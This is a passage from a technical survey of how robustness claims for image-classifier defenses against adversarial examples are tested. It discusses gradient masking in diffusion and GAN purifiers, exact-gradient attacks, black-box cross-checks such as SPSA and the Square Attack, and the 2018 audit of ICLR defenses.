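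Their CIFAR-10 experiments show a similar trade-off. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, a targeted attack succeeded 1.1% of the time against a network not trained on noisy images, but that network's clean accuracy was 14.7%, little better than guessing. Training on noisy images raised clean accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%.

Gaussian noise can nevertheless support a proof. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose the network gives that label with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and the attacker pushes the image straight towards it. A push of L2 length $R$ then lowers the probability to

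$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half, so that the label still wins the vote, as long as

$$R < \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the result. This lower bound on robustness doesn't involve a gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

The guarantee holds only up to that distance. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 color image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 12, so the successful attacks by Gao and colleagues at that budget don't contradict it. The defender also has to make a cautiously low estimate of $p$ from a limited number of draws, which leaves a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong.

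## Defenses that run a long computation before classifying

Some defenses clean an image by running a neural network over it many times, with each pass starting from the output of the last. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN worked this way in 2018, as do current defenses based on diffusion models. Even if every step is differentiable, the loop can produce the vanishing or exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues describe. Computing exact gradients through a long loop also takes a lot of memory, and the shortcuts evaluators use to save memory have produced many inflated robustness figures.

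### A product of a hundred Jacobians

Suppose a defense passes an image $x$ through $K$ steps before classifying the result, $x_K$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_K} L$$

where $J_k$ is the table of derivatives (the Jacobian) of step $k$. If every step multiplies small differences by 0.9, then 100 steps multiply the gradient by $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027. If every step multiplies them by 1.1, the factor is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,781.

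A loop that runs gradient descent can easily both shrink and grow differences. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies a difference along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1-\eta c$. This factor is 0.9 when $\eta c$ is 0.1, and 1.1 when $\eta c$ is $-0.1$.

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient by one factor would have little effect on it. But if each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9 in one direction and by 1.1 in another, the two components end up differing by a factor of about 500 million, and adding them in 32-bit arithmetic loses the smaller one completely. After 1,000 steps, the smaller factor rounds to zero and the larger one is too large to store.

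Even with perfect arithmetic, the gradient of a long computation may be accurate only for changes much smaller than an attack's step. For example, a loop can round a pixel slowly by moving it 10% of the way towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, 100 times. The slope at 0.42 is 0.000027, which is correct because small changes there nearly disappear. But a pixel that starts at 0.52 ends near 1 instead of 0, and the slope at 0.42 gives almost no indication of that. If a loop amplifies small changes instead, the slope can be as large as 13,781. Extrapolating from that slope, a change of 0.001 would move an output pixel by almost 14, which is impossible if pixels run from 0 to 1.

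### Three repairs and their costs

The fix that needs the least computation is to apply BPDA to the whole loop, for example by replacing the loop with the identity function on the backward pass. Each attack step then requires one run of the loop and one ordinary gradient of the classifier, but the resulting gradient is less accurate.

Athalye and colleagues' second repair, reparameterization, avoids the loop altogether. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Writing the adversarial image as $x = h(z)$ gives

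$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

and the attacker can search over $z$ with gradients that pass through $h$ only once. This requires a suitable $h$ that can produce images close enough to the original. It also requires the real purifier to leave those images alone, which an approximate one may not do.

The third repair computes the exact gradient but uses checkpointing to save memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result inside the network at every step. With checkpointing, the forward pass stores only the image at the start of each step and any random noise the step used. The backward pass goes through the steps in reverse. It recomputes each step, multiplies the gradient by that step's Jacobian, and discards the step's intermediate results.

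Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. They describe the memory use as constant. The storage needed for images still grows with the number of steps, but 100 CIFAR-10 images take up only about 1.2 megabytes. Running time is a bigger problem than memory. A full evaluation of one diffusion defense on 510 images took them nine days. If the true gradient vanishes or explodes, the gradient computed with checkpointing does too.

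### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (2017) is based on the idea that adversarial examples lie where natural images are rare. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model trained only on clean images, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes. PixelCNN estimates how likely each of the 256 brightness values is for a pixel, given the pixels before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and changes each value to the most likely one within a fixed distance of the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the defense takes 3,072 steps in sequence, and each step includes a choice that has no useful derivative.

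PixelDefend's designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed an attack on the complete system because its gradients would vanish and take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA, treating PixelDefend as the identity function when computing gradients, and reduced accuracy to 9%. This approximation is good because PixelDefend can't change any pixel value much.

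Athalye and colleagues attacked a version of PixelDefend that used PixelCNN++, a later version of the original generative model, because a trained copy was available. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input image $x$ with the closest image that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce. The GAN's generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify $x$, the defender runs gradient descent from several random starting points to find the $z$ that minimizes the distance between $G(z)$ and $x$, then classifies $G(z)$.

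Samangouei and colleagues attacked the defense by differentiating through this inner search. They put no limit on the perturbation, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so these failures provide little evidence about robustness. Athalye and colleagues concluded that differentiating through the search had broken the gradient.

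Exploding factors are a more likely cause than vanishing ones. The image $x$ enters the search at every step, so the gradient is a sum with one term per step. Jacobians that shrink the terms from early steps still leave those from the last few steps, whereas Jacobians that stretch the early terms make them dominate the sum.

Athalye and colleagues' first attack on Defense-GAN used reparameterization. They searched among the generator's own images by solving

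$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong. A perfect search would leave such an image unchanged, because it is already one the generator can produce. The attack always found an adversarial example, at an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended network. It took 50,000 iterations, or less than a minute, per image.

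The real defense nevertheless resisted these images. Its search is approximate and usually ends at a different image from the one the attacker submitted, so the condition $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ fails. For the second attack, Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA to the actual search and reduced accuracy to 55%. They report a maximum distortion of 0.0051 for the successful examples. This appears to be the L2 distance divided by the 784 pixels, which would make the distance about 4.0, almost three times the distance needed to fool an undefended network.

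The break was only partial because the attack that finds the best adversarial examples assumes a perfect search, while the one that works on the real search has only a rough gradient. The remaining 55% accuracy is an upper bound on the defense's robustness. It is hard for the defender to rely on, because improving the search would bring the defense closer to its stated design but would also make the first attack work.

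### Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. In 2022, Nie and colleagues turned this into a defense called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the input,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; n$$

where $n$ is random and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original survives. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation. The model then removes the noise, taking 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

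*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking such a defense: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory, and randomness. Evaluators usually handle the randomness with EOT and have tried several ways around the other two.

According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), BPDA was at first the usual attack on diffusion-based purification. But the identity function, which BPDA substitutes for the purifier in the backward pass, approximates a diffusion model poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared several purifiers and found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while diffusion models change the structure of even clean images.

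Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. This method needs little memory but accumulates numerical errors. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Du and colleagues reran an adjoint attack on 100 images and averaged 50 purifications of each result, the attack lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%.

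A third approximation, the surrogate process, computes the gradient through a shorter version of the defense with fewer, larger steps. The attacker then tests the finished image on the full version. In Du and colleagues' test, this attack left the defense with 50.59% accuracy and took about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 minutes using exact gradients.

These are their results for BPDA and exact gradients on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, at 8/255 and with 50 purifications per image:

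| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Another diffusion defense (DDPM) | 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model, smooth version | 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based model in the last row needs a closer look. Its purifier takes 1,500 noisy steps downhill on an energy function $U$, which a network computes. The Jacobian of one step is

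$$J = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2} \nabla^2 U$$

The original network used leaky ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so the second derivative of $U$ is zero almost everywhere. This makes $J$ the identity and the exact gradient the same as BPDA's. To get a more useful gradient, Du and colleagues trained a new energy model with smooth units.

They compare their 6.08% with the 54.9% that the original defense's designers had reported under BPDA, but those figures come from different models. The 6.08% should be compared with the 49.80% in the table. The original model still had 53.5% accuracy in their re-evaluation. It may be as weak as the smooth model, but showing this would require attacking the original, perhaps with gradients from the smooth model.

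### When an exact gradient is wrong

Even evaluators who used checkpointing sometimes computed the wrong gradient. In *DiffBreak* (2024, last revised February 2026), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found several faults in earlier attack code.

The first is a rounding error in the time value that a denoising network takes as input to indicate how far along the process is. A popular software library stores this value in one number format, while checkpointing code may recompute it in another, so the backward pass runs the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. On one test image, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself by the end of DiffPure's 100 steps. Kassis and colleagues interpret this to mean that the computed gradient was nearly perpendicular to the true one, though a computed gradient close to zero would give the same figure. They think several earlier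 attacks probably had this fault.

The second fault affects guided defenses such as GDMP, which pull the image back towards the original input at every step to preserve its content. The input therefore affects the result along many extra paths, which ordinary checkpointing leaves out of the gradient. The pull is often a gradient too, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software drops by default. On a test image, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient.

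A third fault is in the attack code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The code ran the defense with small steps but computed the gradient as if the steps had been larger, using images stored from the small-step run. The surrogate process avoids this mismatch by using the larger steps both to run the defense and to compute the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and reported much lower accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

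| Defense | An image counts as robust if | Earlier figure | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | one purification is classified correctly | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | all 20 final purifications are | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| DiffPure | all 10 are, at every attack step | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | all 20 final purifications are | 40.97% | 10.55% |
| GDMP | all 10 are, at every attack step | 31.05% | 7.03% |

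The earlier figures come from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) where the rule uses one or 20 purifications, and from Wang and colleagues where it uses 10. The new attacks also differed in other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to coding errors. For example, Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 draws per gradient for the first row, while earlier studies typically used 10 to 20. In the same single-purification test, the much simpler surrogate process had already reduced DiffPure to 48.28%.

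The stricter rules also lower accuracy on clean images. With a single purification, DiffPure misclassifies about 11% of them. If every image had the same 11% chance of failing on each draw, 31% would be classified correctly on all ten. Failures are concentrated in difficult images, so the true figure is higher, but Kassis and colleagues don't report clean accuracy under the ten-draw rule to compare with the 17.19%.

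A majority vote over ten purifications gives a fairer comparison of the gradients, because an occasional unlucky draw no longer affects the result. With this vote, DiffPure had 72.27% accuracy against attacks using BPDA, 43.75% with the surrogate process and 39.45% with exact gradients. Most of the false robustness came from BPDA's poor approximation of the gradient. Replacing the surrogate process with exact gradients lowered accuracy by about four more points.

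The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the gradient computation leaves out the guidance paths, no gradient from the loss reaches the input. The defense's published accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single failure counted. The majority-vote result is the better measure of the effect of the missing gradients.

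### What remains of diffusion purification

Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have fallen from about 71% to roughly 40–50%. *ADBM* (2024) independently reports 45.83%. Standard adversarial training achieves similar accuracy at the same budget.

Much of the remaining robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a figure of 16.8% in an evaluation with controlled randomness. An attacker who knows the draw is stronger than the usual white-box attacker, so this result doesn't contradict the higher figures.

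DiffPure loses more accuracy when the attack limits how different the image looks instead of how far each pixel moves. Kassis and colleagues used such an attack, spreading smooth changes over many neighboring pixels, and reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote of 128 purifications. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a variant of DiffPure under the same kind of attack. These results show that the defense's robustness is narrow, but they don't lower its accuracy under an L-infinity limit.

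### Evaluating new purifiers

Many newer defenses still rely on approximate gradients. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls exact gradients for DiffPure impossible and uses the surrogate process, as does *NADD* (2026). Judging by the comparisons above, using the surrogate may overstate robustness by roughly four to nine points. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses BPDA and tries to compensate with up to 200 steps. Extra steps help if the errors in the gradient average out, but not if the approximate gradient consistently points in the wrong direction.

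*FlowPure* (2025) compares its defense's accuracy under BPDA and DiffHammer, and interprets the small gap as a sign of less gradient masking. But the gap would also be small if the purifier were close to the identity function, or if both attacks used poor gradients. Kassis and colleagues' findings about DiffHammer's code make poor gradients a serious possibility.

If exact gradients for the full defense take too much computation, an evaluator can start with a shorter version. *Keep It Real* describes a test of a diffusion purifier with only nine steps, which was short enough for ordinary backpropagation. After 100 iterations of PGD, the purifier's estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1% on 64 images that the model had initially classified correctly. The attack took two days on two GPUs. An earlier attempt to train a network as a stand-in for a diffusion purifier had used about 2,000 GPU-hours.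 But the shorter version is a weaker defense, so testing it can't replace testing the full one.

Checkpointing code should be tested separately. During the backward pass, every recomputed image should match the stored one exactly, which requires reusing the same times and random noise. Du and colleagues also compared their gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation and found differences of only about one part in a million. An evaluator can make the same comparison on any loop short enough to fit in memory.

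Neither test is certain to detect a missing guidance path, because the recomputed images can match exactly even when the gradient omits one of the routes by which the input affected them. The evaluator can find this fault by checking the gradient against a measured slope, as described earlier.

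## Cross-checks with attacks that do not use the defended model's gradient

The repairs described so far give the attacker a better gradient, but a mistake in a repair can make a weak defense look strong. An evaluator can therefore check the result with black-box attacks, which never differentiate the defended model.

### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on one model and applies them to another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the first model is a substitute that the attacker trains on the target's answers:

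1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a network $F$ on these labels.
3. Create a new image from each existing one, where $F_y$ is the substitute's output for the target's label $y$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big)$$

4. Query the target for the new images' labels, retrain $F$, and repeat from step 3.
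5. Run FGSM on the finished substitute and submit the results to the target.

The third step concentrates queries where the output is changing, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the images, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn. The set of images doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Extending only a random sample in later rounds reduces the number of queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. The attacker makes these queries only once, however many images he attacks afterwards.

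The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. Papernot and colleagues built one to attack a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitute was only 67% accurate, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples generated from it at ε = 0.3.

The attack also fooled distilled networks, as noted earlier. Its results against adversarial training were mixed. Papernot and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples and measured these attack success rates:

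| Training ε | Attack ε | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The substitute's examples did far more damage to the first network than direct ones of the same size, which is evidence of masking. The 71.25% success rate doesn't show that the network failed at the budget it was trained for, because the attack changed pixels by up to 0.4 and the training used only 0.15. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training at ε = 0.3 prevents the black-box attack. But both attacks took a single gradient step, so the low success rates at ε = 0.3 don't show whether a multi-step attack would succeed.

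Transfer attacks work poorly if the substitute differs too much from the target. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) tested a defense that uses a neural network to clean each image before classification. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the defense kept 75% accuracy against examples built against the classifier alone. PGD on the whole system, which was fully differentiable, reduced accuracy to 0%.

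*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. To make transfer attacks more likely to succeed, Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute model similar to the target and generating examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

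### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only the predicted label. It starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. At each iteration, the attack:

1. takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same;
2. takes a small step towards the original;
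3. keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise returns to the previous one.

Near a flat decision boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps. It has converged when it can no longer take useful steps towards the original input.

Saturating the softmax doesn't hinder this search, because it doesn't change the predicted label. Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where FGSM failed. They describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size to those for ordinary networks. Their table gives squared distances, which more than doubled on CIFAR-10. Taking square roots gives median distances about 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10. With Carlini and Wagner's earlier logit attack, the increase was also small on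 MNIST and larger on CIFAR-10.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini–Wagner attack. An evaluator with a fixed perturbation limit can stop as soon as the adversarial image is within it, which often takes far fewer passes.

Because the attack minimizes L2 distance, it may concentrate the change in a few pixels and exceed an L-infinity budget. It can also stop at a local minimum, so it is worth running more than once. Against a randomized defense, a single chance misclassification can make the attack accept an image that the defense usually classifies correctly, and the search then continues from that image.

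### SPSA and the 2018 defenses

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the model's scores. If $J$ is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, the attacker wants to lower $J$. For each estimate, the attacker draws $n$ random directions $v_i$, with every entry +1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

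The attack then takes a step against $\hat g$ and returns to the allowed region, like PGD.

Each difference measures the combined effect of changing every pixel at once. Multiplying by $v_i$ recovers one pixel's own slope plus noise from all the others, and the noise averages out over many directions. If the loss is locally linear and all $d$ slopes have the same magnitude, the estimate gives a pixel's slope the right sign with probability of about

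$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{d-1}}\right)$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient estimate from 16 random directions has the correct sign at 53% of coordinates, barely better than guessing, while an estimate from 8,192 directions has it at 95%. For a 224 × 224 color image, 8,192 directions give the correct sign at only 59% of coordinates.

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps. With two evaluations per direction, this comes to as many as 1.6 million evaluations per image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. These are some of their results:

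| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the comparison attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% (transfer) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% (transfer) | 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% |

The PixelDefend result comes from only 100 images and a modified version of the defense. Still, it is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA, a different method. Against adversarial training, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, and succeeded where PGD had failed on just 0.2% of images. This is consistent with PGD working well.

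Uesato and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding to 1%, but they did so by averaging gradients over the random draws, not with SPSA.

SPSA can still estimate a useful gradient when a flat region is narrower than its step $\delta$, which was 0.01 in these tests. On a wider flat region, every difference it measures is zero, and so is its gradient estimate. Randomness in the defense can also hide the small differences that SPSA measures, as Brendel and colleagues point out for score-based attacks in general.

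### The Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the model's scores without estimating a gradient. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the attack first adds vertical stripes to the image, randomly changing each stripe's color channels by +ε or −ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets the change to each color channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps the new image only if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score shrinks.

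The squares shrink as the search goes on, from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 on a 224 × 224 image with the paper's ImageNet settings. The early, large squares make big changes that the later ones refine. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters also cover small square areas. Changing the same number of randomly scattered pixels took an average of 339 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, compared with 73 for squares.

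The standard limit is 10,000 queries per image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on every image within it. They also tested an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained under an L-infinity limit. Under an L2 budget of 2.5, this network masks its gradients:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 36.0% |
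| SignHunter (gradient-free) | 94.9% |
| SimBA (gradient-free) | 75.8% |
| Bandits (gradient-free) | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

An evaluator whose only cross-check was SignHunter or SimBA would have found nothing wrong with PGD. SignHunter did badly because its L2 version tries only the corners of a small box inside the allowed region.

Gradient masking can affect the Square Attack, although the Square Attack paper says it doesn't. If the model returns only probabilities and they have rounded to 1 and 0, most squares the attack tries won't change the measured gap between the class scores, so they give it nothing to guide its search. Using the logits fixes this. A randomized defense can also stall the attack, because one unusually low score can set a target that later squares fail to beat. Some defenses, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), are designed specifically to stop score-based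 attacks.

### Why success proves more than failure

A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, but it gives the attacker a derivative for every pixel rather than a label or a few scores. Attacks without gradients therefore usually need far more computation to lower the model's accuracy by the same amount.

In Uesato and colleagues' tests on an undefended ResNet-50, SPSA with 256 directions per step and up to 300 steps left the network with 29% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255. With 8,192 directions, accuracy fell to 0%. The smaller attack would have made a network with no defense look partly robust. Running the attack on an undefended network with the same number of queries reveals this problem.

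An adversarial example is valid however it was found, because anyone can check that the perturbation is within the budget and that the model misclassifies the image. Each success on an image where PGD failed therefore lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Combining the attacks image by image

Under the rule that an image is robust only if every attack on it fails, the final robust accuracy for $N$ images is

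$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{a} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{attack } a \text{ fails on image } i\big]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Images that the model misclassifies before any attack count as failures of the defense. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on three images that the model classifies correctly:

| Image | PGD | Transfer | Square Attack | Robust? |
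|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fooled | Correct | Fooled | No |
| Truck | Correct | Fooled | Correct | No |
| Ship | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| **Accuracy** | 67% | 67% | 67% | **33%** |

Each attack alone leaves 67% accuracy, but only the ship is classified correctly under all three, so the combined accuracy is 33%. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack would give 67%. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports its "worst" accuracies this way, so the accuracy under all its attacks combined could be lower.

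*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, which runs two versions of APGD, FAB and the Square Attack, and combines their results image by image. FAB is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

An evaluator computing the final robust accuracy can save time by running each attack only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on. But diagnosing masking requires every attack's result on every image.

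### Query budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use very different numbers of queries. The 2025 malware study mentioned earlier allowed only a few thousand, while *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) used 1,000,000 against an adversarially trained MNIST network, spread over five runs with limits from 10,000 to 400,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues had used the same total on such networks, with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. Their Square Attack left Madry and colleagues' network with 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack at the time.

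Some query counts include gradient computations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts both forward and backward passes, and allows 4,000 to 12,000 queries for a whole set of attacks. AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 by the same count. These budgets would be small for attacks that see only scores or labels.

Scionis and colleagues combine results by recording the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds for each image. If attack $a$ needs a distance $d_a(x)$, the combined distance is

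$$d(x) = \min_a d_a(x)$$

As with a single attack of this kind, sorting the distances gives the whole accuracy curve.

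## The audit of nine ICLR 2018 defenses

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. BPDA, reparameterization and the use of EOT against randomized defenses come from this audit.

### How they chose and attacked the defenses

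Athalye and colleagues audited the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. That makes 12 defense papers at ICLR, although they counted 13 in their conference slides. An earlier version of the audit covered eight defenses, so some accounts give the result as "seven of eight".

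The auditors tested each defense under its designers' threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and how much the input may change. If the designers had tested on both MNIST and a harder dataset, the auditors used only the harder one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 images and tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label for each.

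They re-implemented the defenses and, according to the slides, first reproduced the original results, which used weaker attacks. Without this step, a low score might have been due only to a faulty re-implementation.

### The results

| Defense | Type of obfuscated gradient | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
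| Image transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% |
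| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 15% |

The first seven defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of them, reducing their accuracy to 9% or less, and partly defeated Defense-GAN. They did not disprove the claims made for the last two defenses.

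The two L2 budgets are probably on different scales, even though they look identical. The one for image transformations seems to be a root-mean-square change, and the one for Defense-GAN seems to be the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels.

The papers introducing thermometer encoding, image transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend also proposed combining these defenses with adversarial training. The table shows each defense without it.

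### The dimensionality detector

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a given point. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The dimension $m$ can be recovered from this growth:

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the number of nearby data points in place of volume. If $r_i$ is the distance from an image to its $i$-th nearest neighbor, the estimate from $k$ neighbors is

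$$\frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

The estimate is high when the neighbors are all about equally far away. Four neighbors at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimate of 1.7, while four at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.5.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have higher LID than ordinary images. Natural images fill only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible pixel values, and an adversarial perturbation can push an image out of it in many directions. Their detector computes one LID value per layer from the distances between a network's activations for the input and for 100 normal images. A logistic regression then uses these values to classify the input as adversarial or not.

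On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 98.94% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random harmless one. Ma and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by solving

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x-x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\text{LID}(x'))\big)$$

The first loss rewards a wrong label, and the second rewards a low LID score. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and on every MNIST image when the detector used only the layer before the softmax. It always failed when the detector used all layers, but its LID term covered only one layer. Ma and colleagues concluded that including LID in the attack's objective did not make detection harder.

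Athalye and colleagues instead took the high failure rate as a sign that the attack was stuck, because it had no fixed limit on the perturbation. LID is differentiable, but its gradient is valid only for the image's current nearest neighbors. As the image changes, other images become its nearest neighbors, and the direction that lowers the score for the old neighbors may be wrong for the new ones. The attack therefore produced images that were either not adversarial or still detected.

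Athalye and colleagues got past the detector without differentiating it. They attacked the original classifier until it was highly confident in a wrong label, instead of stopping just past the decision boundary. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% with changes of at most 0.015. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

These figures come from the audit's appendix and don't match the 5% at a budget of 0.031 in the main table. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker. The appendix and the table may count different things. If the classifier was still right on 2% of images and the detector caught 3% of the others, the combined defense would have handled about 5%. That would not explain why the budgets differ. Either way, the detector offered almost no protection.

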